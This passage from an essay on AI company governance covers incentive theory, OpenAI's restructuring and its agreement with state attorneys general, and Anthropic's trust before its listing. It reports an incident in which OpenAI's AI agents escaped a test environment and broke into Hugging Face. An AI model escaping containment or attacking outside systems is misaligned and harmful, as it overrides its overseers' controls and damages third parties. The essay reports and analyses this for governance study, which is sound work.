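provided that the agent should do some of both. B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The C terms describe how quickly effort becomes burdensome to the agent, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work that one more unit of measured work displaces. The top line is therefore the value of extra measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. The bottom line grows with the agent's dislike of risk (r) and the unreliability of the measurement (σ₁²), both of which make a strong incentive more costly.

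For example, suppose that an extra hour spent on sales is worth $100 to a company but displaces 45 minutes of safety work worth $160 an hour. The company gains $100 and loses $120, a net loss of $20, so it should not reward sales at all.

Investors can measure an AI company's revenue every quarter. Safety is harder to measure, because a disaster with a 1 in 200 chance will probably not happen even if managers are careless. Investors who judge managers on revenue can therefore draw effort away from safety even if they do not oppose it. A regulator that judges a company on a fixed set of safety tests can cause a similar distortion, because managers may neglect dangers that the tests do not cover.

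Holmstrom and Milgrom described several ways around the problem. A principal can weaken the reward for the measured task, or even pay a fixed wage. It can give hard-to-measure tasks to a different person, which is an argument for a separate safety team. It can also restrict what the agent may do, since "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives". The power to stop a model's release is one such constraint.

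Large companies have tended to do the opposite, tying most of a chief executive's pay to financial results. *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2021) examined 20 companies whose CEOs sat on the board of the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives. On average, 91% of a CEO's 2018 pay depended on performance, which the companies judged mainly by financial measures. Only three linked the bonus to a numerical target for the welfare of anyone other than shareholders, such as employee safety.

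### A release decision in numbers

In this invented example, an AI company worth $1,000 billion has finished a model. Delaying it for more safety work would cost the company $10 billion. Releasing it now would add a 0.5% chance of a disaster that would bankrupt the company and do $5,000 billion of harm in total, including the company's lost value. The safety work would remove this risk. Everyone compares the cost of delay with their expected loss from release, which is the size of their loss multiplied by its probability.

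| Whose interests count | Loss in a disaster | Expected loss from release | Preferred choice | Probability of disaster above which they prefer delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Society | $5,000 billion | $25 billion | Delay | 0.2% |
| An investor who owns the whole market | $3,000 billion | $15 billion | Delay | 0.33% |
| The company's shareholders | $1,000 billion | $5 billion | Release | 1% |
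| The company's shareholders, if release brings a certain fine of $1.8 billion | $1,000 billion, plus the fine | $6.8 billion | Release | 0.82% |

The shareholders prefer release because they have limited liability: they can lose their investment but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. In a disaster, they would lose $1,000 billion and other people would bear the other $4,000 billion. The shareholders do not count the $4,000 billion, so they take a risk that costs society, on average, $15 billion more than it saves.

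Making managers more loyal to shareholders would not help, because perfectly loyal managers would release the model. *Misalignment* (Schwarcz, 2015) makes this criticism of financial rules that try to align managers' interests with investors' but ignore harm to outsiders. *Addressing Excessive Risk Taking in the Financial Sector* (Global Solutions Initiative) describes the same pattern at large financial firms, whose ventures can have a positive expected value for investors but a negative one for the public.

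The investor who owns the whole market represents all diversified shareholders as a group, since their other shares would also lose value in a disaster. This investor would rather wait, because the expected loss of $15 billion is more than the $10 billion cost of delay.

The fine in the table is $1.8 billion, or 3% of the company's $60 billion annual turnover. Even if the company is certain to pay it, release costs the shareholders an expected $6.8 billion, still less than the cost of delay. The fine would have to exceed $5 billion, about 8% of turnover, for shareholders to prefer delay. If the regulator had only an even chance of imposing the fine, shareholders would count it as $0.9 billion.

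The power to block the release changes the outcome without changing what shareholders want. Investors can offer managers enough money to outweigh a penalty, but this does not work against an enforced ban. The principals in Bernheim and Whinston's model cannot block a single decision because they cannot see what the agent does. A public release is visible, so a regulator or safety committee with the right authority can require the company to wait.

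The outcome then depends on the judgement of whoever can block the release. If the chance of disaster were 0.1% instead of 0.5%, society's expected loss would fall to $5 billion, and releasing would be better for everyone in the table. But a regulator whom the public blames for accidents, and never for delays, might still block it. If the chance were 1.5%, shareholders would expect to lose $15 billion and would choose to delay even without a regulator.

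The interests of shareholders and society therefore conflict when the chance of disaster is between 0.2% and 1%, but no one can estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster that precisely. A safety committee's power to block a release is much weaker if it has to rely on the company's own estimate. Managers could tell the committee that the risk is 0.1% when their own staff believe it is 0.5%, and get a release approved that the committee would otherwise have blocked.

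### Do managers with two masters answer to neither?

A common objection to split governance is that a manager who is answerable to two masters is answerable to neither. Bebchuk and Tallarita provide most of the reasoning behind it in their criticism of stakeholder governance, which relies on corporate leaders to weigh the interests of employees, customers and the public as well as those of shareholders. The argument has five premises:

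1. Shareholders' interests often conflict with other people's. A company that already pays enough to keep good staff can still raise their wages by cutting dividends.
2. No agreed rule says how to weigh these interests, or even whose interests count.
3. Managers therefore use their own discretion, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether they tried to strike a fair balance.
4. Managers' pay and jobs depend on shareholders and hardly at all on anyone else.
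5. Managers can cite other people's interests when they resist shareholders, but those people gain no vote and no right to sue.

If this is true, a duty to serve two interests makes managers less accountable to shareholders without making them accountable to anyone else. Bebchuk and Tallarita add that such a duty can delay better protection for the public, because lawmakers may think companies are already dealing with the problem. Bebchuk and Tallarita prefer outside measures such as consumer regulation and carbon taxes.

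Colin Mayer, another scholar of corporate governance, replied in *Shareholderism versus Stakeholderism* that boards make difficult trade-offs under any system, including one that serves only shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita answered that they objected to relying on leaders' discretion, not to the difficulty of the choices. They also doubted that a legal duty to balance interests would restrict that discretion much. In a separate study with Kobi Kastiel, they found no difference between the choices of leaders who were legally allowed to consider other interests and those who were required to. PBCs depend on the same kind of duty, so this finding is discouraging.

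However, the fourth premise is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. If managers' pay and jobs depend so heavily on shareholders, the managers do answer to someone. They can escape that accountability only by using their second duty to weaken the shareholders' powers. This happened in the 1980s and 1990s, when most American states passed laws against hostile takeovers, justified partly by concern for employees and communities. At a company where the founder has most of the votes, though, the other shareholders already have little power.

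The fifth premise is true of public benefit corporation (PBC) status alone, but not where the second overseer has powers of its own. A regulator can penalise an AI company, and the OpenAI Foundation can replace the directors of the business. The objection is therefore strong against an unenforced duty but much weaker against a body that can impose consequences.

Bebchuk and Tallarita also considered letting different groups elect their own directors. They expected the majority to marginalise the other directors, or the board to become deadlocked. OpenAI avoids this division because the foundation appoints the whole board. At Anthropic, the trust can elect a majority, so the founders' directors could be outvoted. A deadlocked board would delay a release that needs its approval, but would let one through if managers may release a model unless the board stops them.

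### The case for overlapping checks

*Corporate Governance and Systemic Externalities* (Armour and Gordon, 2012) lists three conditions under which maximising a company's share price also serves society. The share price must reflect the available information about the company. Investors must be able to protect themselves from the company's risks by spreading their money across different investments. And the law must make the company bear the cost of the harm it does.

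Their 2014 article, *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*, argued that the last two conditions fail at banks and similar firms, whose collapse can damage the whole economy. Contracts cannot protect people who never deal with the bank. Lawsuits also do little to help them, because courts generally do not compensate purely financial losses. After an oil spill, for example, a hotel with oil in its swimming pool can claim its lost profits, but a hotel a few streets inland usually cannot, even if its guests stay away. And if the harm comes from the bank's bankruptcy, the bank has no money left to pay for it.

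Regulation then has to be the main safeguard, and Armour and Gordon argued that the pursuit of a higher share price undermines it. Managers can make their business safer, but they can also move into activities that the rules do not cover or lobby for weaker rules. Lobbying may be the better investment for shareholders, since a regulator could respond to a safer method by requiring more. Armour and Gordon cited a 2012 study by John Coates, which found that companies in regulated industries spent more on political contributions than other companies, and that larger contributions were associated with higher shareholder returns. They concluded that it is "unsafe to rely on regulation alone".

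Armour and Gordon also argued that share price is the wrong target even for most of a bank's own shareholders, who are in the same position as the whole-market investor in the example above. Delaware's Court of Chancery rejected a similar argument in McRitchie v. Zuckerberg. Armour and Gordon proposed holding bank directors and officers personally liable for carelessness that contributed to large losses at the bank itself. Shareholders could then sue while the bank was still solvent. They said they were much more confident about the problem than about this solution.

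Their reasoning applies only partly to AI companies. When a bank's collapse causes the harm, the threat of liability comes too late to matter. An AI disaster would probably happen first and then bankrupt the developer, so its shareholders would have something to lose (the expected $5 billion in the example). But if a model disabled a payment system, much of the harm would be financial and the developer might never have to pay for it, so its shareholders would expect to lose even less than $5 billion. The argument about lobbying applies to any company with much to gain from weak rules.

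Bebchuk and Tallarita agree with Armour and Gordon that outside rules are necessary, but disagree with them about whether to change a company's internal governance as well. If outside rules are likely to have gaps, a check inside the company can catch some of what they miss. Suppose a regulator and a safety committee each fail to spot 20% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of those models will get past both. If both rely on the same test results from the company, they may miss nearly the same models, and the second check adds little.

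Overlapping checks also have drawbacks. If each body wrongly blocks 10% of safe models, again independently, together they will block 19%. Each may also work less hard because it expects the other to find the problem, much as each principal in Bernheim and Whinston's model leaves the others to pay the agent for effort. Two bodies are therefore most useful when each has its own information and its own reason to act.

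### When profit and safety agree

Investors and the public often want the same thing. A company that loses money when its product harms people has a financial reason to be careful, and Bebchuk and Tallarita consider such care no different from ordinary concern for shareholder value.

Liability aligns shareholders' interests with society's when the company can afford to pay for the harm. Suppose release adds a 5% chance of $500 billion in harm instead of a 0.5% chance of $5,000 billion. Society's expected loss is still $25 billion, but a company worth $1,000 billion could pay the whole amount. If courts made it do so, its shareholders would also expect to lose $25 billion and would choose delay. Liability is therefore better at preventing moderate harms than at preventing the largest ones.

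Reputation can matter even when no court awards damages. In the original example, suppose that release also adds a 5% chance of a smaller accident that drives away customers worth $120 billion to the company. That raises the shareholders' expected loss by $6 billion, to $11 billion, so they would now rather wait. Customers apply this pressure most reliably when the fault would harm them directly. A bank that uses a model to process payments will care whether the model makes errors, but it has less reason to care whether the same model helps a stranger attack a power grid.

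Staff can hurt a careless company by leaving, as the researchers who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic did. But employees who own shares profit from a successful release, so their financial interests may be closer to the investors' than to the public's. Studies have found that companies with satisfied employees tend to have higher shareholder returns. Bebchuk and Tallarita pointed out that this shows only that some considerate policies pay for themselves, and a company that has adopted them all will still face choices in which more safety means less profit.

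Managers may be more cautious than either group of owners. Armour and Gordon noted that a manager's career is tied to one company, whereas a diversified shareholder can absorb the loss if that company fails. Companies often grant stock options to overcome this caution, because options pay well if the share price rises and cost the manager nothing if it falls. An AI company that wanted its managers to worry more about a disaster could start by granting them fewer options.

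## What did the attorneys general obtain from OpenAI?

In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional business. In return, OpenAI left its nonprofit in control of the business's board and confirmed that a committee of the nonprofit could stop a model's release. About thirteen months later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its safety practices, but the claims he announced rest on general state law rather than on that agreement.

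### From a charity to a capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory that would share its findings royalty-free. Training large models cost far more than donors gave, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion and received a right to up to $100 billion in future profits, or 100 times its investment, according to The Conversation. Profits above the caps were to go to the nonprofit, whose board also controlled the subsidiary.

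Investors had a contractual right to money but could not vote on the directors. The charity kept control, but most of the work moved out of it. The charity's yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024, it received $4,433 in contributions and granted $7.6 million. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, cautioned that tax forms are a poor guide to whether OpenAI was pursuing its mission because they do not show whether the product serves humanity.

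### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, came from outside.

Sutskever assembled about seventy pages of internal messages to show why Altman and Brockman should not be running OpenAI, according to a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that the blogger thezvi reviewed in *OpenAI #16* in 2026. He sent the messages in a form that would disappear after reading. Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman on 17 November. On a call afterwards, the board pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception, and people on the call remembered him replying, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the reporters that he did not recall saying this.

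The board had full legal power to dismiss Altman, since no investor or employee had a vote on the decision. But more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and employees stood to lose a planned sale that would have let them cash out their shares. Altman worked from his house in San Francisco, spending more than twelve hours a day on calls, in what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". He has maintained that he first meant to accept the dismissal and that others persuaded him to fight it. thezvi thought the New Yorker's account differed from his.

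When Altman came back as chief executive, D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept a seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair of the new board.

People who took part still disagree about whether safety was the reason for Altman's dismissal. In its announcement, the board accused Altman of a lack of candour and did not mention a dangerous model. The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review the episode. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the review, but not the full text. The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about product safety. Two months later Toner said on a podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, trust and safety were hard to separate, because a board cannot oversee safety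 procedures if it cannot believe what its chief executive says about them. Stokel-Walker wrote three years after the dismissal that people still dispute exactly what happened.

### The conversion plan and its reversal

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would become debt if the company did not restructure. It had two years to do so, according to Engadget's *Labor and nonprofit coalition calls on California AG to stop OpenAI*. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business and left the nonprofit mainly to hand out grants.

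Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing the plan on 9 October 2024. She hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to judge whether the charity would get a fair price. Bonta ran a parallel investigation. Both acted as supervisors of charities. Jennings's office described this charity's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

Opponents of the plan took their objections to Bonta. Meta wrote to him that the conversion would "flout the law". In the spring of 2025, a coalition that included the California Teamsters union and the nonprofit LatinoProsperity petitioned him to stop it. They accused OpenAI of failing to protect its charitable assets, and cited the replacement of the board that had dismissed Altman as a reason for the state to step in. OpenAI answered that it was not selling the nonprofit but "doubling down on its work".

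On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Jennings has an interest in claiming credit, but OpenAI also cited its discussions with the two offices in its announcement. The company did not concede that the law had required the change. In a letter to Bonta ten days later, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its obligations and that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

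OpenAI's position was weaker than the letter suggests. A lawsuit by an attorney general to protect charitable assets could have kept the conversion in doubt past the investors' deadline, even if OpenAI eventually won. The deadline therefore probably gave the two officials leverage over OpenAI, as it did the investors.

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. Investors received ordinary shares without caps on their profits, and OpenAI valued the foundation's stake at $130 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but that OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services. Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their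 intended purpose and prioritised safety.

### Who appoints the company's directors

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), or MOU, dated 27 October, lists those concessions in 28 numbered paragraphs. Jennings issued a separate statement of no objection the next day, and her office published a list of the commitments that statement depended on. The two sets of terms mostly match.

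Paragraph 2 of the MOU gives the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the business's directors. It also gives the foundation the power to remove them, but does not describe that power as exclusive. Delaware's list makes the same distinction. The wording does not rule out other shareholders having some right to remove a director, although only the foundation could choose the replacement.

These powers come from a special type of share, Class N, and last as long as the foundation holds it. To protect this arrangement, paragraph 7 requires the foundation's written approval before the business sells itself, changes its mission, issues more Class N shares or creates most other kinds of shares with a vote on directors. But paragraph 2 leaves the foundation's board free to give up the Class N shares. An investor who wanted control would therefore have to persuade the foundation's directors,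 most of whom also sit on the business's board.

Paragraph 3 gives the business the same mission as the foundation, as defined in the foundation's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI deleted "safely" from its tax filing, but the effect is limited because a tax form does not amend the certificate. Jennings's office described the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of advanced AI, so at least one of the two officials understood safety to be part of it.

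### What the directors may consider

Paragraph 8 departs most from ordinary company law. On safety and security issues, the business's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Directors of other public benefit corporations (PBCs) must also weigh profit. OpenAI had to put this rule about safety and security into the business's charter.

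In the example of the model that fails a safety test because it helps people break into a power grid, the directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the danger against the loss of a $500 million contract. Under the rule, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the contract and ask only whether releasing the model would serve humanity.

A director could still bring money into the decision indirectly, by arguing that the revenue would serve the mission. The MOU does not define a safety or security issue, so the board must first decide whether the rule applies. Buying more computing power, for instance, could be a matter of growth, safety, or both.

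The MOU also requires the business to publish the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, and Delaware's list requires it to use those principles in carrying out the mission. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes the charter's statement that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A member of the public could not sue the business's directors to enforce that statement, but the attorney general can enforce the duties the foundation's directors owe to the public.

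### The safety committee

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. Paragraph 9 requires a contract between the foundation and the business that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. Under paragraph 11, the committee can require protective measures, including halting a model's release, even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The foundation must notify Bonta's office before making any material change to the committee's authority.

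The committee can halt a release but does not have to. Neither agreement sets a level of danger at which the committee must act, requires it to publish its decisions, or lets an attorney general overrule it. OpenAI had already given the committee its powers by a board resolution in September 2024, so the officials mainly gained protection against OpenAI quietly withdrawing those powers.

Both states require the committee's chair to sit on the foundation's board but not on the business's. They named Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as the first chair. He may observe every meeting of the business's board and its committees, and must receive all the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety. The committee's other members can sit on both boards. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quotes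 Bartlett, who expected the committee to have a "pretty active role" but considered its eventual membership an open question.

Within a year, the foundation also had to have a director besides Kolter who served only on its board. Delaware's list requires two such directors, including the chair. California's paragraph 14 calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) in addition to the chair. If "current" meant already on the board in October 2025, a new recruit would not have qualified, but the simpler reading is that anyone on the board at the deadline would count.

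### Notice, duration and remedies

The foundation must give Bonta's office at least 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control of the business, a change to its mission, a reduction of the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The office can hire experts to review the proposal at the foundation's expense. The office cannot veto the proposal, so if it objects, it has three weeks to persuade OpenAI or go to court. Under Delaware's list, Jennings gets "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance", which could cover more decisions, but the list doesn't specify how many days.

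The MOU stays in force until both parties agree in writing to end it. The Superior Court in San Francisco resolves disputes under it. The agreement sets no fines and does not provide for undoing the restructuring if OpenAI breaks a promise, so a judge would have to decide the remedy. Delaware's published list does not specify a court, penalty or expiry date.

Bonta's promise not to object also depended on OpenAI having given his office accurate information and left out no material facts. The final paragraph reserves all of the attorney general's rights. If he discovered that OpenAI had misled him, he could therefore reopen the question of the restructuring itself, while breaking a later promise would more naturally lead to an order to comply.

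The remaining terms concern resources, reporting and the directors' independence:

| Subject | What the MOU requires | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headquarters (paragraph 1) | Both the foundation and the business keep theirs in California | Directors' other duties come first |
| Resources (13) | The business gives the foundation staff, research and models free of charge; the foundation's board settles disagreements | Covers only what the foundation reasonably requires for its mission |
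| Independent directors (15 and 16) | They hold a majority of the business's board and every seat on its audit, pay and nominations committees | The business's board decides who is independent |
| Public reports (17) | At least one a year on progress towards the mission | No outside check and no set measures |
| Meetings with the attorney general's office (18) | Members of a foundation committee are available twice a year, and senior staff of the business every quarter | No list of information that OpenAI must bring |
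| Training (21) | Directors on both boards study their separate duties every year | The business's own compliance officer helps teach the course |

### Nine directors on both boards

By October 2026, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the board of the business, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published to mark the MOU's first year. The report card is probably the work of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations. Its writers quote a May 2026 letter to Bonta as their own, and the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) announced that the coalition had written to him that month to ask him to revisit the deal.

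The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led work at OpenAI on keeping language models in line with human intentions. Christiano's appointment to the foundation's board on 9 September 2026 met the separate-director requirement about seven weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* says OpenAI met the MOU's minimum requirement but not its intent, and suggests that the uproar over the Hugging Face break-in influenced the timing. Kolter and Christiano can attend the business's board meetings, ask questions and take what they learn back to the foundation, where the other nine directors can outvote them.

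Some overlap between the two boards is defensible. Directors who know the business can judge its safety claims better than outsiders who meet a few times a year, and paragraph 8 obliges them to put the mission first on safety whichever board they are sitting on. But the foundation's power to replace the business's directors is meant for when those directors have got something wrong, and the nine people who sit on both boards would have to conclude, as directors of the foundation, that they had failed as directors of the business.

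Complete separation would not remove every financial motive either, because the foundation's wealth is largely OpenAI shares. A release that raised OpenAI's value would give even an independent foundation more to spend on its causes. By December 2026 the foundation had become the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to a New York Times report reposted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It had pledged $1 billion in grants for the year from March 2026.

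Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since he saw no sign that it had ever made the business follow its values. The nonprofit's directors did dismiss the company's chief executive in 2023, which is at least a partial exception, but they could not make the decision last, which supports Weissman's conclusion.

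Not For Private Gain (2026), another coalition critical of the restructuring, gave a more guarded assessment in September. It found progress on the foundation's philanthropy but "early warning signs" that the foundation was not overseeing the business as the agreements intended, perhaps because it lacked staff and access. The coalition also acknowledged that much of the relevant information was not public. The MOU's annual reports, the first of which was due in late October 2026, could supply some of it.

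### Who approves a release

Under OpenAI's safety framework, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The foundation's committee can intervene, but a release does not have to wait for its vote. This does not fit well with the MOU's "effective approval right". An approval right protects the public most if no release goes ahead until the committee agrees. If the committee must instead step in to stop a release, it depends on managers to tell it about problems in time.

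A dispute in February 2026 showed how much can depend on management's reading of the rules. OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a high risk for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without the safeguards that the framework required at that level, and so of breaking California's AI safety law. OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that it believed this model lacked such autonomy. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the model had gone through its "full testing and governance process".

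OpenAI may have been right about the model, but it interpreted an ambiguous rule in its own favour and explained its interpretation in the safety report released with the product. An independent committee could settle this kind of question before a release. In its public answer, OpenAI relied on the process as a whole and did not say what the committee had decided.

The *OpenAI Report Card* also criticises OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams in roughly two years, including the one responsible for preparedness, shortly before the Hugging Face break-in. Under the MOU, the foundation is entitled to staff and resources from the business but has to ask for them. The MOU does not require the foundation to staff and resource its safety committee properly, although the *Report Card* says it does. Staffing is still a practical worry, because a committee of part-time directors needs its own people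 to check what managers tell it.

### Musk's lawsuit and the directors' outside investments

Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, sued it in 2024, claiming it had accepted his money as a charity and then abandoned its nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, and in May the jury rejected it because he had waited too long to sue, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026). The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its promises as a charity.

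The trial produced evidence about the financial interests of OpenAI's leaders. The *OpenAI Report Card* uses it to list companies that do business with OpenAI and in which those leaders have stakes. About two months after the MOU, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, whose shareholders include Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company with which OpenAI has discussed buying power. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI.

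A director can disclose a stake and leave the room while others decide, so these interests do not prove that anyone misused a position. They do raise the question of whether OpenAI meets the MOU's requirement for independent directors with no relationship that "could compromise their judgment", a standard that the business's own board applies. EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate the Cerebras contract and to find out whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office. If OpenAI already knew of the deal in October 2025 and its leaders' interests in it were material, failing to disclose those interests would undermine the condition on which Bonta had agreed not to object.

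### The California and Delaware investigations

Bonta did act against OpenAI in 2026, but over a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) refers to the industry's compliance with "California laws" and does not mention the MOU. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing information, and had strengthened its safeguards and notified affected organisations (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reported that the Federal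 Trade Commission and a coalition of 15 states were also making inquiries.

On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the business, OpenAI Group, in San Francisco, alleging that they had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair and fraudulent business practices. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment. Bonta also accused the company of obstruction. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reported that the complaint describes OpenAI's answers to his subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

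Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company took misalignment seriously and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. No court has yet tested the allegations.

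Bonta could bring both of the claims he announced against a company that had never been a charity. The MOU allows this because it preserves each side's rights in other litigation. General law also suits the facts better than the MOU does. The MOU mostly settles who decides about safety and what they may consider, so to win under it Bonta would have to show that OpenAI had broken one of those promises, whereas a public nuisance claim concerns the danger itself. The break-in also happened during testing, before there was any release for the safety committee to halt, although the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models.

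The suit still raises doubts about how well the MOU works. The MOU entitles Bonta's office to quarterly meetings with senior managers and "timely information" about OpenAI's operations, yet he needed subpoenas to ask about the incidents and was dissatisfied with the answers. He also sued the foundation, which was supposed to keep the business safe, along with the business itself.

Delaware has also opened an investigation into OpenAI. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on 2 November that Jennings's department had served the company with an investigative subpoena, a year after approving its restructuring. Jennings can investigate OpenAI both as a supervisor of charities and as an enforcer of general law, and it is unclear which power she is using. If she is relying on the 2025 commitments, Delaware could become the first state to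 test them.

### OpenAI's planned share listing

Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* that OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026, days before several states subpoenaed it over possible harm to users. A confidential filing lets regulators review a company's documents before the public sees them. The end of Musk's lawsuit had removed one obstacle to going public, but OpenAI was still unlisted in November and did not plan to list before 2027.

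The MOU does not forbid a listing or require Bonta's consent to one. But unless the foundation agreed otherwise, most new kinds of shares could not carry a vote on the directors. A listing would make it easier for shareholders to sue the board, because it lowers the stake they need for a balancing claim. If a shareholder complained that a safety delay had cost money, however, the mission-only rule would be an obstacle, because it forbids the directors to take that cost into account.

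## Who controls Anthropic now that its shares are listed?

Anthropic's founders and lawyers wrote the terms that protect its mission, and revised them in the months before the November 2026 listing. No attorney general negotiated those terms. The Long-Term Benefit Trust still chooses most of the directors, but the seven co-founders now have a say in one of those choices. They can also end the trust if enough other shareholders agree.

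### Why public benefit status was not enough

Anthropic's 2023 explanation of its reasoning began with externalities, the costs or benefits that a transaction imposes on people who took no part in it, as when a factory pollutes a river. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over prices and terms, but the general public has no contract with the company and so cannot charge for the harm it suffers. Anthropic argued that the larger a company's externalities are, the less ordinary corporate governance serves the public, and it expected AI's externalities to be larger than any before.

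Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) allowed directors to weigh the public's interests when deciding, for example, whether to release a model. But only shareholders could elect, remove or sue the directors, so they could remove a director for putting safety first if they preferred profit. Companies also often pay directors in shares, which gives directors a personal stake in the share price. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", which could elect and remove directors but had nothing to gain from a higher share price.

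Anthropic expected the trustees to deal with long-range questions rather than manage the company. One such question was whether its leaders had good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks when skipping the tests could bring the models to market sooner. In most daily decisions, the company wrote, public benefit and commercial success go together, because safety research requires advanced models and revenue pays for them.

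The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means it exists to pursue an aim and has no named beneficiaries. Its aim is the same as Anthropic's. The trustees must use their powers to make sure the company responsibly balances shareholders' financial interests with its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. They can favour directors who care about safety, but they have no duty to put safety first.

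### The trustees and their slow path to a majority

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah led charities that work on health in poorer countries. Zach Robinson led the charity Effective Ventures US, and Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

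Matheny left the trust in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. Christiano later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, in September 2026. Shah still chairs the trust, whose members now include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, according to DT Next's *Corporate experiment*.

The trust gained the right to choose two of Anthropic's five directors in July 2024 and a third in November, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post that quotes the charter at length. The third seat was due by May 2027 at the latest, but it came early because Anthropic raised $6 billion, which also triggered the change.

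The trustees used these rights slowly. They were due to elect their first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce their choice, Jay Kreps, until May 2024. According to Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, their appointees first became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when they appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. This met Anthropic's promise of a majority within four years, but the trust had by then been entitled to one for about 17 months.

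### Five classes of shares

Anthropic made its plans for the listing public on 26 October 2026, when it filed a preliminary registration statement, as Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reported. The company has five classes of shares, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* sets out from a revised version of the prospectus:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
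| --- | --- | --- | --- |
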